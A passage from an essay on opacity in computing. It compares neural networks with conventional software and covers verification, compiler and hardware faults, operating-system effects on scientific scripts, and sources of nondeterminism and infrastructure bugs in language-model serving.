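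That seems too quick, because nonlinearity affects whether a short description exists. Without it, each layer of a network does no more than multiply its input by a matrix of weights, and any number of such layers reduces to one:

W₃(W₂(W₁x)) = (W₃W₂W₁)x

A network with 100 inputs, ten layers of 1,000 units and one output has about nine million weights. If all its layers were linear, someone could multiply them out and replace the entire network with a weighted sum of 100 terms. Nonlinear units between the layers block this shortcut. Size and nonlinearity can therefore work together in a way that a test of one property at a time will miss. (Søgaard considers the general objection that the properties might interact. He replies that not all deep networks have all five and that he has found no small model with inference-opacity. He does not claim to have proved that size is the only source.)

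His verdict on instrumentality also depends on what he was testing for. He argues that a hidden unit in a small network is no more mysterious than mass, which can be calculated from volume and density, and that a decision tree that uses mass is still easy to follow. But mass already has a name and a place in physics, while the quantity u in the score program has neither. That program would still pass his test, because a reader can substitute the definition of u and see why the program gave each score. A quantity with no assigned meaning can therefore cause representational opacity in a very small program without causing inference-opacity.

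### What a network has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge draws a related distinction. How-opacity concerns how a network changes its function in response to data, and what-opacity concerns what the network has learned, meaning which features of the data its success depends on. Boge thinks how-opacity is continuous with the opacity of computer simulations, but what-opacity is peculiar to deep learning. People who write a simulation build their ideas about the thing they are simulating into the code. People who train a network may decide only what the inputs and outputs mean, and the network can then exploit a pattern that nobody has thought of.

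In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke describe a particle physics experiment in which Baldi and colleagues trained networks to detect signs of a hypothetical new particle. A network with five hidden layers received only quantities that come more or less directly from the detector. It outperformed shallower methods that also received quantities physicists had worked out for the purpose, such as the masses of short-lived intermediate particles. The deep network had apparently found useful information on its own, but its success did not show what that information was.

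Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek tried to identify such information by removing it. They simulated collisions with and without another hypothetical particle and measured how well a network could tell the two apart. Then they reweighted the data so that every value of a chosen quantity, such as the reconstructed mass, was equally common and the network could no longer use it to distinguish the collisions. For one version of the particle, the network did no better than chance once the mass was removed. For a second version, it retained some ability until the physicists also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew off. They knew which quantities to try because they had designed the hypothetical particle themselves, but they might not know this for an unexpected discovery.

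Søgaard doubts that what-opacity affects only deep networks. Experts have similar trouble explaining the predictions of other learning methods, such as large combinations of models. To be unique to deep networks, what-opacity would therefore have to differ subtly from inference-opacity.

### Laplace's demon

To judge whether the opacity of machine learning models is unique, Boge and Grünke ask whether even an ideal calculator would find them opaque. They borrow this calculator from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence vast enough to work out the entire future. They call opacity contingent if such a being could overcome it, and fundamental if no being could.

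The simulations at the Large Hadron Collider are opaque because they are complex and combine a great many models and adjustable settings. Machine learning adds a second kind of opacity, which comes from its method. The computer may adjust the weights over tens of thousands of rounds without the researcher intervening, and nobody can work out the steps from the final weights. Both kinds of opacity are contingent. Given the data and the starting weights, the demon could repeat the training.

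Boge and Grünke are less sure about model-opacity, their term for ignorance of the physical process behind a pattern that a machine has detected. They speculate that it may be fundamental, because no procedure seems to lead from a pattern to the right theory, however fast one can calculate.

They nevertheless conclude that machine learning has no monopoly on any of the three. Scientists have always depended on work by colleagues that they could not check and on instruments that they only partly understood. Their example of model-opacity is Johann Balmer, who in 1885 found a formula for the wavelengths of certain lines in the light from hydrogen. In modern units it is

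λ = 364.5 nm × n² / (n² − 4), for n = 3, 4, 5, …

With n = 3, Balmer's formula gives 656.1 nanometres, very close to hydrogen's red line. The formula matched the measurements, but nobody could explain it until the early quantum theory of the atom. In Niels Bohr's 1913 version, n is the number of the energy level from which an electron falls. So for 28 years, physicists could carry out every step of the rule without knowing what n stood for, even though a person had fitted it to data and it had only one constant and one whole number.

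Boge's later argument that what-opacity is peculiar to deep learning does not contradict his earlier view, because he was comparing deep networks with simulations, which their makers base on a theory. A deep network can differ from a simulation in this respect and still resemble Balmer's formula, which had no theory behind it.

Boge and Grünke end with the reservation that a physicist can ask a colleague which intuitions led to a discovery, but cannot ask a machine. People can now ask a language model, though its answer might not describe how it arrived at a result. Lipton raised this problem in 2016 about a system in which one model chose actions and a second explained them in words. The second model had learned to imitate explanations by human players, so its explanations could be plausible without describing how the first model had chosen.

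Human explanations have the same weakness. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all happened to have bushy eyebrows. She may diagnose the next such patient partly because of his eyebrows without realising it. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) observes that people are often opaque to one another and can be opaque to themselves.

### A transformer with known meanings

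A regression differs from a deep network in size, form and origin, so it is hard to tell which difference makes the network opaque. *Tracr* (Lindner et al., 2023) presents a compiler that translates a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, without training. The result has the same form as a trained transformer but a different origin.

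One simple program of this kind calculates, at each position in a sequence, what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. For the sequence x, a, x, x the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The program marks each x with a 1 and every other symbol with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position and passes it from layer to layer. Tracr reserves separate places in this list for the symbol, the mark and the average. It sets the weights of one layer so that the layer fills in the mark. An attention head, a component that takes weighted averages across positions, computes the average. Tracr sets the head's weights so that all positions up to the current one count equally and the result goes into the place for the average.

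Like a trained transformer, the compiled network is continuous and nonlinear and works by multiplying matrices, but its makers can say what each of its numbers stands for. A transformer's architecture is therefore not enough to make it representationally opaque, and how the network was produced seems to matter more.

The comparison is imperfect because compiled networks are also much smaller and tidier than trained language models. Lindner and colleagues went on to compress some of them using gradient descent, the usual way of training a network in small steps, so that the variables had to fit into fewer places. Some variables then overlapped, and a single number could partly represent several of them. This suggests that optimisation can produce distributed representations when space is short, even in a network that started with a separate place for each variable.

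The importance of origin is compatible with Søgaard's point that two networks with identical weights are equally hard to understand, because opacity is relative to a person. Someone who received the weights of a compiled network without the program would know much less about it than Lindner does. Origin matters because people who write a program know what they want each variable to do and usually record it, if only in the names. Gradient descent produces the weights without any such record.

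## Can anyone understand the source code of a large program?

The programs that Lindner and colleagues compiled into networks were only a few lines long, but most programs that people rely on are much longer. According to a Eurozine essay on the history of complaints about opaque software, the Hubble space telescope has two million lines of code, the Firefox browser about ten million and Facebook more than sixty million.

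Conventional software looks most transparent at the level of its source code. People wrote the code in languages meant for people to read, and an expert who has all of it can look up any line. It is less clear whether that expert can work out what the program will do in every situation, and why.

### Counting paths

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that scientists cannot work out the pattern of errors in a program of more than about 300 lines. Their argument rests on conditional statements, which are instructions of the form "if this holds, do that". When the computer reaches one, it can go either of two ways. A program with one conditional statement has two possible paths from start to finish, a program with two has four, and each further one doubles the number. Symons and Horner estimate that ordinary code contains about one two-way branch for every ten lines,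 so a program of M lines has

2ⁿ paths, where n = M/10

A 1,000-line program, which is short by present standards, would then have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, paths. A tester who tried one path every second would need roughly 10¹³ times the age of the universe. Machines would also be too slow. A later paper, *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019), supposes that the only delay per test is the time light takes to travel one metre. Testing every path would still take about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

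(The figure of 300 lines is slightly too high. Symons and Horner put 2³⁰ at roughly 10⁸, and say that testers could get through a program of that size in five to ten years. But 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, which at one path per second takes 34 years. The limit on their assumptions is nearer 280 lines, and their argument does not depend on the difference.)

Symons and Horner deny that a sample of tests is enough to estimate the errors in a program, because nothing guarantees that those errors follow a random pattern. For a thermometer, a hundred or so readings are usually enough. If it is right at 20 degrees and at 22, it is very probably close to right at 21. A program that is right at 20 and 22 may still be wildly wrong at 21 if somebody wrote a special rule for that value.

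Testers can estimate how often a program fails by running it on randomly chosen inputs. Suppose they draw 3,000 loan applications at random from those a bank receives, and the program handles all of them correctly. If it failed on one application in 1,000, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that failures are rarer than one in 1,000 for applications like these. But the test doesn't show where any remaining errors are, and the failure rate may change when different people start to apply.

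The kind of knowledge that matters depends on the program. Symons and Horner remark that nobody needs to test how a car's airbag software behaves above 300 miles per hour. But a single untested path through a pacemaker's software could be fatal, so its designers keep the number of paths very small.

The count of paths can also mislead. The formula assumes that the branches are independent. If a program compares one applicant's income with 100 different limits, it has 100 branches but only 101 possible outcomes, because all that matters is where the income falls among the limits. (Loops, which repeat some instructions, push the number of paths up again.)

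Programmers do not usually try to understand a program one path at a time. Suppose a lender's program starts with a fee of 0, tests 100 independent conditions, and adds a fixed charge for each one that is met. The program has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but a programmer can show that the fee is never negative by checking only that it starts at 0 and that none of the 100 charges is negative. Those 101 checks cover every path. Programmers call a statement that remains true throughout, such as "the fee is at least 0", an invariant.

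If one of the questions takes 5 off the fee for loyal customers, the fee could become negative unless every loyal customer's fee is already at least 5 by then. To rule that out, the programmer has to know how this question relates to all the earlier ones. Invariants are therefore easiest to find when the parts of a program have little effect on one another. Programmers try to limit these effects by dividing programs into modules that exchange information only through a few agreed inputs and outputs.

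In *Can we trust Big Data?*, Symons and Alvarado reject modularity as a reply to the argument from paths. They object that joining modules creates new untested paths, even if each module is reliable on its own. This objection again relies on counting paths, and an invariant can cover the paths between modules just as it covered those between questions. They also object that much scientific software developed as a patchwork rather than as a unified design. This is a better argument, because a patchwork may have no agreed inputs and outputs to reason about.

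### Rice's theorem

People who cannot check a large program by hand can write another program to check it, but Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that this approach has a limit. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly answer a given yes-or-no question about behaviour for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The theorem applies to questions such as whether a program ever rejects an applicant, but not to whether it has more than 1,000 lines, which a computer can easily check.

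The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If someone had a perfect checker for the question about rejecting applicants, they could use it to find out whether some other program A ever stops. They would write a new program that first runs A, ignoring any output, and then rejects everybody. The new program rejects an applicant only if A stops, so the checker's answer would settle whether A stops, which Turing had shown to be impossible in general.

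According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, the impossibility depends on three things: a general-purpose programming language, a question about behaviour and the demand for an exact answer. Programmers can avoid it by giving up any one of them. They can use a more limited language. They can also use a language that accepts only programs with the desired property, but then they have to supply what amounts to a proof as they write. Or they can accept a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". This last option is common, but it can be useless in practice if the checker gives 1,000 warnings and only ten are genuine bugs.

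Rice's theorem therefore rules out a perfect checker for all programs. It doesn't show that any particular program is beyond understanding, and people can still prove things about individual programs. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem for analysers, which have to discover true statements about a program, and verifiers, which only have to check statements they are given. They conclude that analysis is harder, which suggests a division of labour in which people find the invariants and computers check them.

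The theorem does not support the idea that machine learning is more opaque than conventional software. A single pass through a neural network of fixed size always takes the same number of steps, so it is certain to stop. In principle, someone could answer any question about its outputs by trying every input the computer can represent, although there are far too many to try in practice. The difficulty Turing and Rice discovered arises with conventional programs, which may loop for an unknown time.

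Symons and Horner (2019) also argue that nobody could completely verify a program that has to do arithmetic, even with unlimited ingenuity, because verification would take infinitely long. The usual axioms of arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers and of infinitely many stranger number systems, and Symons and Horner require a verifier to compare the program with all of them. This requirement seems unreasonable, because a bank, for example, wants its program to be right about ordinary numbers. Most of the numbers in the bank's computers also have a fixed number of digits, so they can take only finitely many values.

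### Programs with proofs

In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed ways to prove that a program meets its specification, a precise description of what the program should do. Symons and Horner point out that the work these methods required grew very quickly with the size of the problem, that people had to find the right proof by inspiration, and that failing to find one did not mean that none existed.

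Researchers later developed model checking, in which a computer searches all the states that a simplified model of a system can reach. Engineers have used it on hardware circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states. They also applied it to a control system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes and found design errors, some of which would have made the buildings less resistant.

The best-known program with a proof of correctness is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware for every other program. A microkernel is a kernel that contains only the functions that cannot safely be moved outside it. Klein (2009) presented a machine-checked proof that seL4's C code is consistent with its specification.

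According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, the kernel consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which represents machine instructions almost directly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of code it covered, and would fill some 3,500 pages on paper. People wrote the proof by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it.

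By Symons and Horner's rule of thumb, 7,500 lines of code have 2⁷⁵⁰ paths, or about 10²²⁶. The proof covers all of them, so a huge number of paths is not enough to show that nobody can know what a program will do.

The proof rests on assumptions, though. In 2009 Klein assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware, the kernel's start-up code and cache management were all correct. (Caches are small, fast memories in which a processor keeps copies of data.) According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output for some types of processor, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The assembly code, the start-up code and the handling of caches and memory addresses could still contain faults, although the developers review them by hand. Trustworthy Systems adds that the hardware must meet its specification and must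 not have been tampered with.

The proofs have grown to 1.3 million lines as the developers added features and proved further properties, including that information cannot leak from one program to another without authorisation. seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violations of the verified properties since 2009. This is the project's own claim, and it does not cover faults in the parts that the proofs assume are correct.

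Few programs could be verified this way at present. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that a conventional, monolithic kernel typically has about a thousand times as much code as a microkernel. Even if proof length grew only in proportion to the code, such a kernel would need a proof of 200 million lines.

Someone who relies on the proof also does not have to understand the 7,500 lines of code, because Isabelle has checked the proof. They do have to understand the specification and accept the assumptions. The people who wrote the proof needed to know the code much better, since they had to find the invariants. A proof can thus give many people justified confidence in a program that only a few understand, but it cannot show whether the specification describes what the program should do.

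### Kludges in climate models

Most large programs have no complete specification, and some have developed in ways that would make one hard to write. Creel discusses the example of climate models, which the philosophers Lenhard and Winsberg wrote about in 2010. Scientists assemble a climate model from many smaller models of things such as the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Whenever they add a new part, they have to adjust the others to make the whole model work again.

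Some of these adjustments are kludges, local fixes with no theoretical reason behind them. A kludge works up to a point, but it is "unprincipled in its design, ill-understood, hard to prove complete or sound", in the definition Creel quotes from Lenhard and Winsberg.

Kludges can hide an algorithm from the people who wrote it. Suppose that a new ocean model makes the Arctic too warm. A programmer finds that the temperatures match observations if the flow of heat from the water is reduced by a fifth, and adds the line `heat = 0.8 * heat`. Two years later, a colleague adjusts the cloud model with this line still in place, so the clouds now partly compensate for the line's effects in other regions. Deleting the line would make the model worse, even though the line has no justification in physics. Nobody can easily tell whether the original fault was in the ocean model, the cloud model or somewhere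 else.

Every operation in this example is in plain view. An expert could run the program, record each step and see the multiplication by 0.8. The scientists have lost something else, namely the match between the program and the algorithm that they believe it carries out. In their published description heat may leave the ocean according to a well-known equation, while the program follows a different rule. Creel makes this point when she says that kludges may alter the nature of a model's algorithm, even if the model appears to have a tidy one. (The number 0.8 may also not stand for anything in the climate, in which case the kludge adds some representational opacity as well.)

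Lenhard and Winsberg think that no method could make some complex climate models transparent in this sense, and that scientists should not try. Creel agrees that kludges will continue to cause opacity, but thinks it is a mistake to give up, because modellers who cannot recover the whole algorithm may still find out how the code carries out one part of it, or what happened in one run. As a matter of policy, Creel is surely right. Lenhard and Winsberg's case also does not depend on technical opacity, because their modellers can look up any operation they like.

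### Programs that outlive their programmers

The Eurozine essay shows that such worries are much older than the current dispute about machine learning. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum devoted a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) to incomprehensible programs. He observed that teams build large systems over many years. By the time such a system is in use, most of the original programmers have left or moved to other work, and no single person or small team understands it any more.

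Weizenbaum argued that when nobody understands a system in detail, decisions come to depend on criteria that nobody knows and that become almost impossible to change. Any substantial modification is likely to stop the system working altogether, so he concluded that such systems can only grow.

Weizenbaum later gave the example of Globus, a program for simulating the world economy that researchers in Berlin were developing in the 1980s. It had about 10,000 lines of code, and he did not think anyone could ever properly understand it. In 2013, the average iPhone app was about five times as long.

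Globus was only slightly longer than seL4, and people managed to prove that seL4 does what it should. If Weizenbaum was right about Globus, its length therefore cannot have been the only reason. He emphasised that large systems result from a history of decisions that is no longer available. The developers of seL4, by contrast, wrote down what the kernel was supposed to do and update the proofs whenever they change the code. However, Weizenbaum's view was an experienced programmer's judgment, and he does not seem to have tested whether a new team with enough time could have made sense of Globus.

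The AI researcher Marvin Minsky thought that the trouble began even earlier, while the programmers were still at work. In a 1967 article that Weizenbaum quoted, he called it a superstition that nobody can write a program without an exact idea of what it should do. Programmers have to get the spelling and punctuation right for a program to run, but they can do that without knowing precisely what it will do. Minsky also foresaw that many people would soon work on the same program from different terminals, with none of them understanding all of it. The saying that a computer only does what its programmer told it to do would then no longer hold, because there "isn't any one programmer".

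The human calculators of the French Revolution at least had a mathematician in charge who could survey the whole calculation. If Minsky is right, a large program may have nobody who can do this. Knowledge of the program is then spread over a group, and parts of it are lost when members leave.

Symons and Alvarado point out that programmers often inherit legacy code, which may be hard to follow, for example because its language has gone out of fashion. The code works, but they may have no way to find out exactly how, or even what it contributes to the larger system. Working around it is usually cheaper than replacing it, and may be the only option when the system cannot be interrupted, as with flight control software. Each workaround adds code whose purpose makes sense only to someone who knows about the old code, so the next programmers have more to puzzle out.

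This also happens outside software. The largest telescope in Scotland, the James Gregory Telescope in St Andrews, is over fifty years old, and engineers have modified it many times. The Eurozine essay reports that its operation depends largely on one retired computer scientist who has learned how the layers of technology fit together. The written records are incomplete and scattered.

If a language model writes the source code, perhaps no programmer has ever understood it. The code can still be readable, with sensible names and helpful comments, and a careful reviewer can understand it as well as any other code. But people who write a program by hand have to understand at least some of it, whereas they can accept a model's code without reading it. The share of an organisation's code that comes from a model is therefore a poor measure of how much its staff understand. Their understanding depends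 on how they review the code and whether anyone records what each part is for.

The time limit in Schliesser's definition also matters here. A team that has to repair a failing system by the evening may find legacy code completely opaque, even if it could work the code out in a year. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made a similar point in 1960 with the example of a driver who brakes only after hitting a wall.

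### Source code as the only documentation

Weizenbaum and Minsky wrote about people who build and maintain programs. Hinsen writes about the scientists who use programs, and compares software documented only by its source code with machine learning models.

Hinsen bases the comparison on what users can observe. If someone types a letter in a word processor, it appears on the screen, and any mistake is obvious. When a program analyses measurements, an experienced scientist may be able to judge whether the result is plausible, but not whether it is correct. Hinsen suggests as a rough guide that software becomes more opaque to its users as more scientific models and data go into it. Since these are what make software scientific, he regards opacity as normal for scientific software.

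Instruments also fail in more recognisable ways than programs do. A small defect in a microscope may produce a distorted image that a trained user will notice, whereas one in a program can cause an error of any kind or size.

Symons and Horner illustrate how long errors can go unnoticed with a 1997 study by Les Hatton, who examined about 15 scientific programs, each at least 50,000 lines long. By their account, at most one significant digit of the results was reliable. A program with that accuracy could not distinguish a reactor temperature of 500 degrees from one of 550. The study is almost thirty years old and its sample was small, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of current software. But it shows that scientists can use programs for a long time without knowing how far to trust the results.

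In other cases the problem is visible in the source code, but people do not look for it. The program nbody6, which simulates how stars and other bodies move under gravity, has about 30,000 lines. Jack Horner counted around 10,000 places where it combines numbers stored with different precision. When he removed these combinations, the results changed. Anyone who had the code and knew the language could have found all of them.

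Hinsen reports that almost no scientific software receives a thorough independent review. The *Journal of Open Source Software* asks its reviewers to check usability and good programming practice, but not correctness, which a few volunteers with little time could not realistically judge. Specialised tools are especially hard to get reviewed because they are too large for one reviewer to assess in a single session and have too few users to pay for a professional audit.

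If a program gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the program, or the scientist may have used it for something it wasn't meant to do. Hinsen points out that only a specification, a detailed agreement about what the program should do, could settle which it was, and such agreements rarely exist outside critical applications. Developers put their assumptions into the code, but users are often unaware of them.

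Whether Hinsen's comparison is fair depends on who the user is. To a biologist who cannot program, 50,000 lines of Fortran and a file of 50,000 weights are equally unreadable. An expert programmer is much better off with the Fortran, because she can search it for the word "temperature", see which parts of the program use that variable and read any comments. A file of weights contains no words to search for. The programmer's advantage is smaller when the Fortran's names and comments are missing, out of date or wrong, as they may be.

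## What is hidden below the source code?

A programmer who understands every line of a program knows only what the source code instructs the computer to do. The result also depends on the compiler, the operating system and the processor, any of which can change it even when the source code stays the same.

### Compilers

In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a way to hide a function in a program so that nobody could find it by reading source code. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret master password whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could find this alteration, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both alterations into any new version of itself that it compiles. The attacker compiles this compiler once and then restores the original source code.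 The source code of the compiler and the password program is now clean, but the master password still works, because people use the existing compiler to compile the next one.

Reading a program's source code is not enough to determine what the compiled program does, because compilation can introduce alterations that appear only in the machine instructions. A patient expert could find them there.

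Compilers also change programs by accident. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, give the example of a five-line function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255. It should return 0, meaning "no", but the version of the GCC compiler shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux turned it into machine instructions that return 1. A computer stores 255 in eight bits as 11111111, and the same bits mean −1 when read as a signed number. Presumably the compiler mixed up the two readings, since 1 is greater than −1. Ubuntu's version of GCC was heavily modified, and the base version did not have this bug.

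The researchers built Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, to find such errors. They compiled each random program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Csmith writes only programs that have a single meaning under the C standard, so if two compilers produce different outputs, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the one whose output differs from the rest is probably wrong.

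Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Programmers often try to avoid compiler bugs by turning off optimisation, the rearrangement of code to make it run faster, but 4 of the bugs in GCC and 19 of those in its rival LLVM appeared even with optimisation off.

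These errors were rare in the newest versions tested. Out of a million random programs, LLVM 2.8 miscompiled about 0.0002% and GCC 4.5 about 0.005%. An earlier version of LLVM had miscompiled 7.5%. The developers had already fixed many of the bugs that Csmith found, so the newest versions may have done better on this test than they would on another. The figures are also old, and random programs differ from those that people write.

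Even a correct compiler can produce code that a reader of the source would not expect. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour", operations for which it requires no particular result. During a routine rewrite of Google's Native Client, which confines untrusted programs so that they cannot harm the computer, programmers introduced a shift of a 32-bit number by 32 places. This operation is undefined, so the compiler was free to do anything with it, and a security check that was still visible in the source code did nothing when the program ran.

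### File order and a chemistry result

Operating systems can affect results in ways unrelated to rounding or compilers. Chemists often identify a molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures how atomic nuclei respond to a magnetic field. Each nucleus's response, called its "shift", depends on the atoms around it. To test a proposed structure, chemists calculate the shifts it should have and compare them with the measured ones.

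Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019), in *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D, Polar Oxazolines from the Cyanobacterium Leptolyngbya sp*, used NMR calculations to study compounds from cyanobacteria. The University of Hawaii's *UH team finds NMR computation glitch* (2019) reports that graduate student Yuheng Luo tried to verify the calculations and found that Mac, Windows and Linux computers gave different answers. According to Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts*, the result was 173.2 on Windows 10 and an older macOS, 172.7 on a newer macOS and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux.

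The team had used the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, a set of Python programs published in 2014. According to ChemistryViews, these scripts combine two types of output file from an earlier calculation. They get a list of the files of each type from the operating system and match the files by their position in the lists. The scripts work only if the operating system sorts both lists the same way.

As a simplified example, suppose a molecule can take three shapes. One type of file contains the calculated shift for each shape, and the other contains the share of molecules with that shape. The predicted shift is the average of the calculated shifts, weighted by those shares.

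| Shape | Shift | Share, lists in the same order | Share, lists in different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 170 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **B** | 174 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 180 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted average** | | 172.2 | 173.4 |

In the last column, the second list begins with B instead of A, so the script swaps the shares of shapes A and B. It still multiplies and adds correctly, and the wrong answer looks as plausible as the right one.

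A reader of the scripts would have found no faulty formula, but could not have learned from them the order in which the computer would list the files, because Python's `glob` module leaves that order to the operating system. *Bug In Python Script May Have Affected Hundreds Of Studies*, a post to a Linux users' mailing list, quotes one of the scripts' authors, who said that the operating system "was able to handle the sorting" when he wrote them. The post says this would never have been true on Linux.

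Neupane's team changed the scripts to sort the files themselves and warn users of possible problems. Past results are harder to correct. The University of Hawaii said the fault might affect more than 100 published studies, a figure that counts papers citing the original method, not papers known to be wrong. ChemistryViews notes that chemists seldom state which operating system they used, so a reader may be unable to tell whether the files were in the right order, even though the scripts are public and chemists know what a shift is.

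### Processors that miscalculate

A processor can also return a wrong result without warning. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a report from Facebook's parent company Meta, describes a program that decompressed stored files. Before decompressing each file, it calculated the file's size and checked that it was greater than 0. The calculation sometimes returned 0 for files that were not empty. The program skipped these files, as it was meant to do with empty ones, and they went missing from the database. The loss became apparent only later, when other software queried the database. A defective processor had caused the error; the check and the formula for the size were both correct.

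Google's engineers encountered the same problem. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) calls the defective parts "mercurial cores". A core is a unit of a processor that can execute instructions independently. Reid (2021), in his notes on the paper, attributes the errors to minor manufacturing defects and reports that Google and Facebook were each seeing a few such cores per several thousand machines.

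If one machine in 1,000 has a mercurial core, a job that runs on 1,000 machines has a 63% chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. This matters for large models, which developers train on many machines at once. But the job will go wrong only if it uses the defective part in a way that triggers the error. The rates are also five years old and concern general-purpose processors, so they may not hold for the specialised chips that run most large models. *ITHICA* (2026) presents a way to check for such errors within a single thread, or sequence of instructions.

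A manufacturing defect persists, unlike the cosmic rays in Creel's example of missing run transparency, which flip a bit and are gone. An engineer may therefore be able to trigger the error again, but the cause is harder to establish. A forum thread, *Cores that dont count*, quotes the Google engineers as saying they "cannot infer much about root causes", because they know little about the hardware's detailed design and cannot use the test structures that chip makers build into it. A manufacturer might learn more from the same chip.

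### One prompt, eighty answers

A trained model depends on all these layers. A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when an operator turns off random choice by setting its "temperature" to zero.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the order in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work is not the main reason a language model's answers to the same input can vary. Engineers commonly assume it is, because adding the parts of a sum in a different order can change the rounding, as with `total`. However, the routines that produce a model's answers normally fix the order in which the cores' results are added. He repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

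The order of addition changes because a server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, each core can do a whole sum on its own, but in a small one some cores would be idle, so the software may divide one sum among several of them.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A single core adding from left to right gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. The same happens at each later step, so the total is 100. If two cores share the work, one adds 100 and 0.4 and gets 100, while the other adds 0.4 and 0.4 and gets 0.8. Their combined total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. When a language model gives two words almost equal probability, a rounding difference like this can change which word ranks higher.

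To see how often this happens, the lab gave an open-weight Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or fragments of words). Next came Feynman's birthplace, which 992 answers gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, but each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so differences like this one led to further differences later in the text.

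A customer cannot repeat the calculation exactly, because the rounding depends on how many other people are using the service at the time, but someone who knew every request in the batch could.

The lab rewrote three kinds of operation so that each adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new code, which the lab had not fully optimised, increased the time for 1,000 answers from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, adopted the method.

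This fix reduces technical opacity by letting engineers repeat a run exactly. It leaves representational opacity unchanged, since they still don't know what in the weights made "Queens" slightly more probable than "New York City".

Rounding can also affect what a model learns. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use one piece of software to produce the answers and another to adjust the weights, and rounding differences can make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same word. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on maths problems this way, the model's scores collapsed partway through. A statistical correction for the mismatch prevented the collapse, and so did making both pieces of software give identical results. Without either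 measure, the rounding differences changed the weights, and repairing the software afterwards would not undo that change.

### Anthropic's three faults

Differences in rounding usually lead to another reasonable answer, but faults in the software around a model can make its answers worse. Anthropic's own account, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes three such faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

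One was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming feature, the ability to handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had much more trouble than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

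Another fault came from a configuration that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

The remaining fault involved a compiler and took longer to understand. Claude's software calculated the probabilities of possible next tokens with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler for the TPUs converted some of these operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two parts of the software could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the software dropped the right one. Anthropic had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, which they thought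 they no longer needed.

But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the compiler. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only about improbable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before and after, and turning on a debugging tool to observe it could make it disappear. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

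### Is the fault in the model?

To users, all three faults looked like a model that had become worse at its job. They can be distinguished from faults in what the model learned because the architecture and weights define a function from inputs to outputs. If the computer calculates that function incorrectly, the fault is in the stack or in the software that handles the model's output. If the calculation is correct and the answer is still bad, the fault is in the function itself.

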